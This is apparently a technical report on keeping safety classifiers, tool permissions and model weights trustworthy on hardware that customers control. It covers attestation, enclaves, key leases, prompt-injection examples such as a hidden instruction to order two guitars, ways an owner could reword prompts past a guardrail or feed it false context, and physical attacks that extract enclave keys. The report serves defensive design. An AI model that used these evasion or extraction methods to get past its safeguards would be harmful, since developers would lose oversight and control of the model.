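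The tags on commands to the laptop's file-deletion mediator would also protect those commands from changes by an ordinary router. However, routers often convert messages between providers' formats, which would break the tags. The developer should therefore send each tagged command as a single block that the router doesn't need to edit.

### When the relay is the user's own device

The laptop's owner is in the same position as the router's operator. As long as the owner cannot extract the keys, tagged messages are as well protected against changes by the laptop as tool calls are against changes by an AEGIS host.

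The sidecar's check does not work on an untrusted device, because both AEGIS and Secure Minions trust the machine that performs it. A dishonest owner could edit the sidecar to report success every time, so the developer's server has to do the check. The server should send nothing sensitive until the component's attestation has passed. For example, if the component needs the password for a company mail account and the server sends it before checking, an edited component would already have a copy by the time the check failed.

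AEGIS's fixed list of destinations would also be useful here. The component could have the mail server's name in its measured code and send the password only over a connection it had verified for that name. The owner could block the connection but not redirect the password to their own server.

Secrecy is much more limited, because AEGIS can hide a prompt from a router's operator, who has no other way to see it, but not from the laptop's owner, who typed the prompt and will read the answer. Any model output that the customer must not have should therefore stay on the developer's server.

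## Running a safety check on hardware the user controls

Some checks have to run on the customer's machine, for example because the customer encrypts prompts before sending them or because a tool works on local files. The developer would want to put such a check in a protected component, where the customer cannot edit it. On most phones and laptops, an outside developer has few ways to do that.

### What app developers can use today

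A secure element can protect a key but has far too little memory to run a classifier. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, would need about 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

Many Android phones also have a TEE, but mostly only their manufacturers can use it. The Android project offers manufacturers a free TEE operating system called Trusty. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Trusty TEE*, a single party develops all of a phone's Trusty apps and packages them with the system's kernel, and outside developers cannot add their own. Each new app adds code that everyone has to trust, so manufacturers have good reason to be selective. Other TEE systems install apps differently, so a developer with one manufacturer's permission might have to redo the work for the next. *Android Virtualization Framework*, a 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference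 presentation, called this kind of TEE "too privileged and fragmented to use".

Their alternative was the protected virtual machine, which runs a small version of Android next to the main one. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview* states that the main system cannot read this machine's memory, even if an attacker has taken over the main system. That would suit a classifier, but the feature exists only on some phones with 64-bit Arm processors, and ordinary apps cannot use it. The project's *Android Virtualization Framework API* explains that Android 14 limited the necessary permission to privileged apps and that Android 15 extended it to all preinstalled apps. Developers can grant the permission manually for testing, but a company that wants it on customers' phones needs a deal with the manufacturer.

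On laptops, Intel's SGX once let any developer create an enclave. TechSpot's *After deprecation, Intel's SGX technology is still messing with users' security* identifies the 9th and 10th generations of Intel's Core processors as the last consumer chips to support it. Intel's list of supported processors contains only Xeon models, which are mainly for servers and workstations, though it may omit older chips. All consumer processors with SGX support an attestation method called EPID, but Intel closed its EPID service in April 2025. An old laptop may therefore still run an enclave but lack the usual way to prove to a server that it is doing so.

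Windows 11 has a newer option, the virtualization-based security (VBS) enclave, which Neowin's *Microsoft outs details, system requirements of Windows 11's new VBS Enclave* describes as a feature for third-party apps. A developer puts the sensitive code in a separate library, and the Windows hypervisor isolates the library from the rest of the app. Microsoft's *Development guide for Virtualization-based security (VBS) Enclaves* covers recent builds of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025. Developers need a signing account with Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Virtualization-based security (VBS) enclaves*.

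Cyber Security News' *Microsoft To Harden The Trust Boundary of VBS Enclaves* reports that VBS enclaves protect secrets even from malicious administrators, which makes them the most practical choice for the laptop app on Windows. But TechSpot reports that Microsoft calls the VBS enclave a "software-based" TEE. Its isolation depends on the hypervisor, so the server would need evidence that the laptop started with a genuine hypervisor as well as evidence about the enclave's code.

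### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for proving that a safety check ran. In their setting, a company offers an AI agent online and claims to check its answers with a guardrail, their term for a safety check around a model. Users distrust the company, which controls the machine and could skip the check to save money. The system works as follows:

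1. The company starts an enclave containing a public program called the wrapper, which includes the guardrail and its settings. The platform measures the wrapper.
2. The company loads its private agent into the enclave. The measurement does not cover the agent, so the company can keep the agent's instructions secret.
3. The wrapper passes the user's input *x* to the agent. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to inputs, outputs and tool calls.
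4. When the response *r* is ready, the wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The platform signs an attestation containing *d* and the wrapper's measurement *m*.
5. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the public code, and recomputes *d* from the question they asked and the answer they received.

Each response gets its own attestation, so the user can check it separately, even offline. Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change, but the tests did not include attempts to break into the enclave.

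The researchers also measured the delay, using one guardrail that looks for unsafe content and another that checks facts through web searches:

| Step | In the enclave | Without it | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check (Llama Guard 3) | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Fact check (Loki) | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |
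| Creating the attestation | 98 ms | Not needed | |
| Verifying the attestation | 5 ms | Not needed | |

Times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. Most customers would accept an extra second in a chat. The server cost $0.192 per hour because the enclave has to keep the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. An ordinary server that could run the agent cost $0.0104 per hour.

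The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe examples (a recall of 0.54), and about four in ten of its warnings concerned safe text (a precision of 0.59). Any of these wrong verdicts could come with a valid attestation, so Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

The wrapper called Llama Guard through an outside service instead of running it inside the enclave, so the attestation proved which service the wrapper was written to call but not which model that service used. The measured delays also leave out the time it would take to run a large classifier in protected memory, which a laptop might have to do.

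### When the developer checks the user's machine

When the check runs on the customer's laptop, the developer's server is the verifier, and the laptop's owner, rather than the company, is the one who might skip the check. The hashes and signatures work the same way with the roles reversed, so the results of the tampering tests should still apply, but the hourly cost does not because the customer already owns the laptop.

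A bigger difference is who controls the hardware. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the attestation keys, whereas the laptop's owner can try to extract its keys.

In the cloud, the agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, so the wrapper receives the real input and output. The laptop app's model runs on the developer's server, and the component on the laptop receives only what the app gives it.

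The signed verdict has to cover the input. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the agent requested the attestation itself, and the hash covered only the response. "Yes, that is safe" could therefore have been a genuine answer to a different question. Similarly, if the laptop sent a signed "allowed" that did not identify the prompt, the server could not tell which prompt had been checked.

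The enclave can also contain unmeasured material. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, and they suggest that the company load only prompts and other non-executable files later. The laptop's component should restrict its files at least as strictly, because the owner supplies them.

### Searching for prompts that the check misses

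Users can verify a guardrail only if its code is public, but a dishonest company can then study the code and find ways around it. A laptop owner with a copy of the classifier could do the same. If each rewording of a harmful prompt had an independent 46% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of five worked would be 1 − 0.54^5, or about 95%. Real rewordings are not independent, because a classifier that recognizes the subject may block them all, but an owner can also learn from each failure.

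The developer can compute the expected measurement itself, so it does not need to publish its classifier. It could reverse Jin and colleagues' arrangement by starting a public wrapper on the laptop, verifying the wrapper, and then sending it the encrypted classifier. The wrapper's measurement would not cover the classifier, so the wrapper should accept only a version the developer has signed.

Even if the classifier is hidden, the owner can submit prompts and see the verdicts. To limit this, the component can be designed to classify a prompt only after receiving a fresh, tagged request from the server. Every attempt is then visible to the server, which can suspend the account of a user who keeps rewording a blocked prompt. This does not help if the developer uses a public classifier like Llama Guard, because the owner can download a separate copy and test prompts on it.

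A counter on the device would be a weaker limit, because an attacker could reset it by restoring older data. Android's protected virtual machines encrypt their stored data, but the Android Open Source Project warns that a powerful enough attacker could still restore an earlier version of it.

### False context and ignored verdicts

The owner can also give the classifier false or incomplete information without modifying it. A request for help breaking into a server may be fine from a security tester with permission, so an edited app could claim that the account belongs to one. It could also leave out earlier messages that reveal the purpose of a harmless-looking question. The component cannot check whether the information it receives is true or complete. For example, an Android protected virtual machine can accept connections from the app that started it but cannot open connections to other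 programs on the phone.

The server has the account's permissions and the earlier conversation, so it can send both to the component with a tag. It cannot do this for facts that exist only on the laptop. If the file-deletion mediator allows the model to delete a folder only when it contains temporary files, an edited app could supply a false list of the folder's contents. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a related limit for agents. A TEE faithfully runs whatever code it receives but cannot verify that the intent behind an action was legitimate.

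Giving the classifier the true input does not help if the app ignores the result. In Jin and colleagues' setting, a user who receives no valid proof can distrust the answer. But here the laptop's owner may want the answer precisely because the classifier would block it, so the server must withhold it when the verdict is "blocked".

### Tying the verdict to what the server releases

For the laptop app, the server can withhold the answer until it has a fresh verdict on that exact request:

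1. The app sends the prompt *x* to the server. The server saves it but does not run the model yet.
2. The server sends the component a new nonce *N* and the context *c*, which includes the account's permissions and the earlier messages. A tag protects both.
3. The component checks the tag and runs the classifier on *x* and *c*. It then signs *N*, H(*x*, *c*) and its verdict with its session key.
4. The server recomputes the hash from its saved prompt and context. It also checks the signature and confirms that *N* is recent and unused.
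5. If everything matches and the verdict is "allowed", the server runs the model on the saved prompt and sends the answer.

The server must use its saved copy of the prompt in the last step. If the app could resend the prompt after the check, the device's owner could substitute a different one.

| What the owner tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Gives the classifier a pancake recipe and sends the server another prompt | The hash does not match the saved prompt |
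| Reuses an old "allowed" verdict | The server has already used that nonce |
| Changes "blocked" to "allowed" | The signature is no longer valid |
| Drops the "blocked" verdict | The server closes the request after a time limit |
| Edits the app to ignore the verdict | The laptop has no answer to display |
| Rewords the prompt until the classifier allows it | This can work, but the server sees each attempt |

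The component attests its session key at the start of the session, so it can sign each verdict without a new attestation. This avoids most of the 98 milliseconds that Jin and colleagues' system took for each verdict.

The server in this example can read the prompt, so it would be simpler for the server to run the classifier. The exchange is more useful when the customer encrypts prompts for a model in a TEE. The component then has to check the prompt, encrypt it itself, and sign a hash of the encrypted version. The server can check that hash against the message it received without reading the prompt.

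Answers are harder to check on the laptop because the owner must not be able to read them before they pass. The server could encrypt each answer so that only the component could decrypt it, and the component would reveal it only after a successful check. But an owner who defeated the laptop's hardware protections could then read answers that had not passed. The server generates the answers, so it might as well check them itself.

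The same rule works for credentials and tools. Suppose the model drafts an email from a company account, and company policy forbids naming certain clients. The company has signed a list of those clients but does not want to upload it. The component can compare the draft with the list and sign a verdict covering the recipient and the full text. If the draft passes, the server sends that exact email using a password it never gives to the laptop. If the server released the password after one successful check, the laptop's owner might be able to send any number of unchecked emails.

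### Why a purely local tool escapes

File deletion does not fit this arrangement because the laptop can delete files without the server. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) explains that a cloud agent's tools inherit the access of the environment they run in, including its files, credentials and commands. The laptop app similarly runs with the user's permissions, so an edited version can delete a folder without going through the mediator. The owner can also delete the folder by hand.

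The server could withhold the model's proposed command until the mediator approved it. This would give an honest user some protection if a prompt injection had misled the model. But it would not stop malware on the device, because a command like "delete /home/ana/old" is not secret and malware could run it without the model.

Sometimes the developer can make a local tool depend on the server. For example, a company could encrypt each file in an archive with a separate key, since the owner could keep any key the laptop received. The server would release each key after a fresh verdict. This encryption would control which files the owner can read. The owner could still delete an encrypted file, so the company would also need a backup on another machine.

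### Tool permissions for measured code

Cloud researchers have combined attestation with tool permissions in more detail. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a platform that runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine. Its customers do not trust the cloud operator, and they trust models, agents and tools only after Omega has measured them.

An Omega agent has no network access of its own. To use a tool, it must send a request to a separate program, the orchestrator, which checks the request against a policy. The policy can restrict the tool, its arguments and the number of calls, or it can require the user's approval. One example policy lets an agent buy an item only once, so a hidden instruction to order two guitars fails. At the end of a task, Omega returns the result with an attestation that covers the model, the agent's policy, the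 user's input and policy, the result and a nonce. The user can then check what ran and which rules applied.

Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack, including stealing data and misusing privileged tools. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without policies and in none with them, although one kind failed only because Omega prompted the user to confirm the action. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time the model took to process a request.

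Blocking the attacks did not fully restore the model's normal accuracy. The largest model tested made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts without an attack. This rate fell to 71% with a malicious instruction in the model's context, and rose to 81% when the policies were active against the attack.

The results probably overstate how well Omega would do elsewhere. Bodea and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the matching policies, used imitation tools, and tested a prototype without the planned hardware barrier between the agents and the orchestrator. The tests are therefore good evidence for checking tool calls against fixed rules, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent could break out and change those rules.

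In one of their examples, which closely resembles the laptop case, an agent in the cloud uses a file tool on the user's device and tries to install a backdoor by editing a startup file, but the policy blocks the edit. This works because the user wants the protection. A dishonest owner controls the file tool and can edit the file anyway. For this developer, the approach is therefore useful mainly for tools that the server controls, such as the company's email.

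Tool servers also need to prove their identity. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for linking models to tools. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for agents, reports that without attestation, attackers can easily impersonate tool servers that connect through this protocol. It describes AttestMCP, an extension that makes a server prove its capabilities when it connects.

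Many platforms base permissions on identity alone. *Agyn* (2026) gives each agent its own certificate when it starts and lets it reach only the services its policies allow. It also keeps each tool's secrets in that tool's container, away from the agent. This limits the damage from a prompt injection, but a certificate does not show whether someone has changed the agent's code. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model.

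*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also checks the software, and refuses a request if the model, a tool or the hash of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) differs from the approved version. It is only a simulation, and its measurements are unsigned because the same program makes and checks them. A laptop's owner could easily fake unsigned measurements, so the server would need signed ones.

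For the laptop app, the server could keep a list of approved measurements and the tools allowed for each. An unmodified mediator might be allowed to send up to five emails per task to addresses within the company. If the owner edited the mediator, its measurement would change and the server would refuse to send its emails, even though the laptop's device key was still valid.

Updates change the measurement too, so the developer has to add each new version to the list before releasing it. On Android 14, a protected virtual machine's secret also depends on its code, and the old machine cannot start after an app update. The developer would have to enroll the new machine and keep any lasting records on the server. The developer should also remove old versions from the list once customers have had time to update, or an owner could keep using a version with a known flaw.

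## Placing the model itself on the customer's machine

The strongest safeguards so far depend on the developer's server being able to withhold an answer. Some customers, however, want the model on their own machines. Data rules may forbid a hospital to send patient records outside its buildings. A ship can lose its connection for weeks, and a factory robot may need an answer faster than a distant server can deliver one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists faster responses and deployment on customers' premises among the reasons to protect a model on hardware the developer does not run. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.)

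Placing the weights on the customer's machine makes a single security failure much more harmful. If the model stays on the server, a customer who gets past a classifier obtains some forbidden answers until the developer notices and closes the account. Someone who extracts the weights can run the model without the classifier or the account rules, train it further to remove its refusals, and give copies to other people. The developer cannot recall those copies or apply later repairs to their safety layer.

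### Releasing the key to an attested machine

The usual protection is to deliver the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that has proved what it is running. NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture, a published blueprint for self-hosted models, works this way. NVIDIA describes theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers, so its design addresses the right adversary. For a hospital, the process would be roughly as follows:

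1. The developer encrypts the weights and prepares an image of a virtual machine that can run the model. It also writes a release policy, which lists the measurements it approves.
2. The hospital receives the encrypted weights and starts the image as a confidential virtual machine, meaning one that runs entirely inside a TEE. It assigns the machine a graphics chip (GPU) in protected mode.
3. The virtual machine sends attestation evidence about the hardware and software, including the GPU, to a key-release authority. The evidence travels over the hospital's network.
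4. The authority compares the evidence with its reference values and the developer's policy.
5. If everything matches, the authority releases the key. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version of this step, the evidence contains a temporary public key, and the authority encrypts the model's key with it. The host that carries the reply therefore cannot read it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, which are readable only in its own memory and in the protected GPU session. Staff can then send prompts through an approved gateway.

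NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties:

| Part | Who runs it | What they should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, virtual machine image and release policy | The model's developer | Access to the hospital's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Key release | A key-release authority | Control of the host, by default |
| Server, firmware, network and storage | The platform operator, such as the hospital's IT department | Readable weights, keys or memory |
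| Attestation and measurement software | A confidential-computing supplier | Keys in use, unless it also runs the key service |
| Rules for prompts, answers and logs | The hospital, as owner of the data | Readable weights or keys |

The design is meant to stop an administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory or copying usable weights from a disk. It does not protect against flaws in the program that runs the model. A carefully written prompt might exploit such a flaw to leak weights from an approved image, even though the image's measurement is correct. A corrupt administrator of the key service could also release the key to the wrong machine.

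NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing. Excluding physical attacks is a serious problem when the server is in the customer's building, because an owner who extracted an attestation key could forge the evidence and receive the model's key outside any protected machine. The version of the design for containers, a way of packaging software, has the same exclusions.

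The hardware is also designed for servers rather than laptops. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the container version list chips such as its B200 GPU, along with AMD and Intel server processors.

### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three options for the key service: using the cloud company's, running one on the developer's own machine, or running one inside the TEE. The cloud company's service is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account there could change the policy and decrypt the weights. Using the developer's own machine avoids that risk, but the developer then has to build a secure key service and check attestations correctly. If the service runs inside the TEE, the key never leaves the TEE, but some TEEs lack the permanent storage this requires.

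A hospital with no outside connection might ask to run the key service itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this breaks the protection if only software rules guard the key, because whoever controls the service can decrypt the weights. For most customers, it is therefore safest to run the key service on the developer's own machine, though this requires a connection whenever the model needs its key.

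For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. They also want the developer to withdraw access from retired TEE images, especially those with known flaws. Otherwise, an attacker could start an old image, obtain the key legitimately, and use the image's flaw to extract the weights.

Encrypting each customer's copy with a separate key would limit the damage if one key leaked. Changing the key later does not protect a copy the customer already has, because the old key still opens it. Someone could also store the encrypted weights for years and wait for a key leak or a weakness in the encryption.

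The image is normally unencrypted, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against putting any secrets in it. They want all parties to be able to inspect its source code and confirm that the finished program matches it. This suits a hospital that worries that the developer might copy its records. The developer can still hide its safety classifier, as on the laptop, by encrypting and signing it together with the weights. If the image accepts only that package, the hospital cannot load the model without the classifier.

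### Lending a model to an untrusted borrower

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration that is very close to this case. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, worked with Mithril Security, a startup that builds enclave software. In their scenario, a custodian leases a valuable model to a borrower, who runs it on the borrower's own machines. The custodian wants three assurances:

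- The borrower cannot read the weights.
- The custodian receives reliable reports of how much computing the borrower does.
- The custodian can shut down the model with a switch the borrower cannot remove.

The partners packaged a model in an Intel SGX enclave and published the code. They based it on BlindAI, an open-source system that the security company Quarkslab had audited. They describe this as a proof of concept that is not necessarily ready for use, because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI accelerators and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. It is good evidence that a developer can combine these functions in one enclave, but weak evidence that the functions would withstand attacks by a determined owner of the machine.

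The customer could block a "stop" command, so a reliable off switch requires the enclave to stop on its own when permission to continue doesn't arrive.

### Why phone designs often protect only part of a model

Phones have much less protected memory than servers. Many phones use TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the system into a normal world for Android and ordinary apps and a secure world for sensitive code. *ASGARD*, a study by Moon, Kim and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, puts the secure world's typical memory at 10 to 32 megabytes. Llama Guard 3 would need about 8,000 megabytes. The secure world also usually has no access to the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), the chip that speeds up AI models.

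Designers have therefore split models between the two worlds. A neural network processes data in layers, and a system called DarkneTZ runs the last layers in the secure world because they reveal more about whether a particular record was in the training data. The earlier layers run outside it. This helps the people whose data trained the model, but the phone's owner can still copy the weights of every exposed layer.

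ShadowNet scrambles the weights of the linear layers, which do most of the multiplication, and runs those layers in the normal world. The other layers run in the secure world, so data has to cross between the worlds repeatedly, and each crossing requires more scrambling or unscrambling. ShadowNet hides more of the model than DarkneTZ does, but it makes the model run much slower.

Many apps use neither method. Moon and colleagues cite research that found a significant portion of models on phones had no protection. Some apps encrypt the stored file but leave the model readable in memory while it runs, so the device's owner can copy it then.

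### ASGARD: the whole model in a protected virtual machine

Moon and colleagues avoid the split by putting the entire model in a protected virtual machine, the Android feature that outside developers mostly cannot use yet. They extended this feature so that the virtual machine can also control the NPU:

1. The phone starts the virtual machine only if the bootloader is locked and the developer has signed the image.
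2. The virtual machine uses attestation to identify itself to the developer's server, which sends it the model over an encrypted connection.
3. A small, trusted part of the hypervisor gives the virtual machine sole access to the NPU. It blocks the main Android system and other devices from the memory they share.
4. The app sends an input and receives only the final result, such as "cat", without the confidence scores.
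5. The hypervisor resets the NPU before anyone else uses it.

The researchers built ASGARD on a development board with a Rockchip NPU. Running MobileNetV1, a small image-recognition network, took 2.01% longer with ASGARD than without protection. Their simulation of ShadowNet took more than four times as long as ASGARD. Some networks include steps the NPU cannot perform, and each switch to the main processor adds delay under protection. Grouping these steps together cut the slowdown for one small language network from 33.9% to 3.3%.

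With ASGARD, speed is no longer the usual reason to leave layers exposed. However, the researchers tested networks far smaller than those behind a modern chatbot, and they gave each virtual machine only 512 megabytes of memory. They also assumed that attackers use only software, so the results apply to malware and to an owner who has taken over Android, but not to one who opens the phone to attack its hardware. An app developer would also need the manufacturer's cooperation, because the design changes the phone's hypervisor.

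### Protecting the accelerator without trusting the host

On a server, another approach is to put all the protection in the accelerator and trust nothing on the computer around it. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-center NPU. The researchers, most of whom worked for Huawei, changed the chip's firmware but not its hardware. Their later design, described in *GUARDAIN*, uses the same approach and also supports training.

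The developer agrees on a secret key with the NPU and sends the encrypted model through the untrusted host. When the host sends the NPU a command to run the model, the NPU cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the weights. It encrypts the answer before restoring that access. The NPU also checks the sequence of operations, because a malicious host could otherwise insert an operation that copied the weights into the answer.

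The measured costs are small for most uses:

| Test | Added time |
|---|---|
| ASGARD, six small networks | From 1.4% less to 6.1% more |
| Ascend-CC and GuardAIn, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, 2,000-token input | 0.91% |
| Ascend-CC and GuardAIn, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, 2,000-token input | 0.028% |
| GuardAIn, GPT-Neo, 50-token input | 16% |
| GuardAIn, loading GPT-Neo | 50% to 71%, or about 0.17 seconds |
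| GuardAIn, training a language model with 162 million parameters | 0.16% |

Longer inputs and larger models require much more calculation but only slightly more encryption, so the percentage overhead falls. ASGARD and the Huawei designs ran on different chips with different models, so their figures do not show which design is faster.

The Huawei designs do not require trusting the host's processor, but they have other limits. GuardAIn supports one customer on one NPU. The Ascend 910A's 32 gigabytes of memory cannot hold a model with 70 billion parameters. The host can also see the model's structure, but not its weights.

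Dhar and colleagues argue informally that physical access to the server would not help an attacker because everything entering and leaving the NPU is encrypted, but they exclude side channels. They also analyze a malicious host and a malicious data owner separately. A hospital would be both, and in their protocol the data owner's key helps approve the sequence of operations. A developer would need to analyze the two roles together before relying on the design.

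### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect encryption of the weights would not stop a customer from training another model on the model's answers. When the model runs on the developer's server, the developer can look for suspicious patterns across accounts, as Anthropic did with the distillation campaigns. But a model running on a hospital's machine can answer millions of prompts without the developer seeing any of them.

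For example, a machine that gives ten answers per second could produce 150,000, the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, in a little over four hours, and the 13 million attributed to MiniMax in about 15 days. Hiding confidence scores, as ASGARD does, makes an image classifier harder to copy. It helps less with a chatbot, because the written answers are already useful training data.

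GuardAIn does not cover customers who copy a model by collecting its answers, but Dhar and colleagues suggest that the developer could add noise to the inputs or refuse requests after a certain number. Attestation can confirm that the running program includes the limit. A limit high enough for normal work may still slow copying. If 500 hospital employees each asked 20 questions a day, they would need 10,000 answers. With a daily limit of 20,000, collecting 13 million answers would take 650 days. However, several customers could pool their answers, and a smaller collection may be enough to copy one narrow skill.

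### Leases and renewal

Once a virtual machine has the key, removing it from the list of approved machines only prevents later releases of the key. The customer can keep the current machine running and block any message from the developer. ASGARD makes this easier for the phone's owner. It stores the model on the phone, encrypted with a key that only the same virtual machine can use, and that machine can later restart without contacting the developer.

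The kind of lease Microsoft recommends for access can also cover the key. The key service sends the key with a signed expiry time, and the measured program erases the key and the readable weights at that time. Before each extension, the service checks fresh evidence and its current policy, including whether the customer is still approved and the software version is still safe. The developer can stop the model by not renewing the lease.

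Suppose each lease lasts for a time *L* and the program tries to renew it at intervals of *r*. If the connection fails just before a renewal, the customer has about *L* − *r* left. If the developer decides to stop the model just after a renewal, the customer can continue for nearly *L*. The developer therefore cannot promise a week of offline use and also promise to stop the model within a day. The last column below assumes ten answers per second and no limit on their number:

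| Lease (*L*) | Renewal attempt (*r*) | Guaranteed offline use | Longest use after a decision to stop | Answers in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 hour | 36,000 |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 23 hours | 1 day | 864,000 |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days | 6 million |
| 30 days | 1 day | 29 days | 30 days | 26 million |

Even if the owner cannot set back the program's clock, the host can pause the virtual machine it runs in. If the program counted only its running time, the owner could spread a seven-day lease over several months without getting more answers in total. That may be acceptable if the lease is meant to limit copying, but it would delay the repair of a dangerous flaw.

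Restarts also pose a risk, because the customer could restore older data to reset an answer count saved on the disk. Keeping the key and the count only in protected memory prevents this, but the machine must then contact the key service after each restart. A ship that lost power at sea could not use its model until it reconnected. The developer could allow offline restarts for a weak model and forbid them for a stronger one.

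Customers also face a new risk of losing access to the model. If the developer's key service failed for longer than the guaranteed offline time, the model could stop working in every hospital at once. The developer could also refuse renewal during a price dispute. A hospital should therefore ask for backup key servers and a contract that limits the reasons for refusal, and it should have an alternative if it relies on the model for urgent care.

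A lease works only while the weights stay inside the protected hardware, because an extracted copy can run without renewal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that recommends TEEs with protection against physical attack for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. NVIDIA's architecture excludes physical attack from its threat model, so it does not meet that standard by itself on a customer's premises. For a model with cyber abilities like Astra's, the developer should keep the weights on its own servers and accept losing customers who need to work offline.

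## What an owner with physical access can extract

Leases on a model, signed classifier verdicts and the release of keys to attested machines are secure only if the owner cannot extract secrets from the hardware. In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks that extract secrets from server TEEs. The equipment cost between about $50 and $1,000.

### Time, tools and no witnesses

A cloud administrator who wants to physically tamper with a server has to do it inside the data center. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric access control and six layers of physical security. An insider would have to get equipment past this security, attach it to a running server and retrieve the data. Several people would probably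 know about the attack, and any of them could report it.

A laptop's owner, or a hospital with a server in its basement, can do the same work in private. They can practice on a second-hand machine and buy another if they ruin it. Published times for the newest attack, TEE.fail, range from three minutes, in a news report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), to about 15 minutes, in the Ritual engineer's essay. That difference could decide whether someone on a data center's night shift gets caught, but it hardly matters to an owner, who could spend a month on the attack.

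According to the same news report, TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. An intruder would have to gain that control, but the owner already has it.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. They differ in what the board does and which machines it works on.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
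|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Target | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 memory |
| Access | The server's memory slots | The server's memory slots | The server's memory slots and the kernel |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
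| What it obtained | An attestation key | Read and write access to protected memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD virtual machine |
| What that allowed | Passing off an unprotected machine as a genuine one | Reading, corrupting or replaying a TEE's data | Forged attestations for unprotected machines, including ones running GPU workloads |

The WireTap attack only reads data. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the parts for the attack are available second-hand. According to the Ritual engineer, the researchers needed less than 45 minutes to get a signing key. They used the key to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data in enclaves, and the network sent them a secret that only genuine enclaves should receive.

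Battering RAM interferes with the memory instead of just watching it. The board used in the attack behaves normally at startup, "passing all trust checks", and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek reports that the same team broke AMD's protections a year earlier with BadRAM, an attack that used $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD fixed that problem in software, but KU Leuven, the university of several of the researchers, says that Battering RAM exploits the hardware's design and leaves no trace.

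*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended WireTap to the DDR5 memory in newer servers. It extracted a key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", which means the machine had every security update and Intel's attestation system rated it fully trusted, so a developer who accepted only fully updated machines would have accepted it.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker who reads a server's memory traffic can learn secrets from the sequence of addresses an enclave uses. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of around $170,000 for the equipment needed, but consider that figure far too high because their own equipment is within a hobbyist's budget.

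### Why the memory encryption fails

A server TEE encrypts data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules. The ciphertext, or encrypted data, depends on a key *k*, the memory address *a* and the data *m*:

*c* = E(*k*, *a*, *m*).

Nothing else goes into the calculation, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

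Suppose a classifier in a TEE always writes its verdict, "allowed" or "blocked", to the same address. The owner cannot decrypt the verdict but sees only two ciphertexts at that address. After seeing which ciphertext precedes an answer, the owner can recognize every later verdict. Secret keys can leak similarly if a program handles them in small pieces with few possible values. Intel describes WireTap as building a dictionary that translates ciphertexts back into data.

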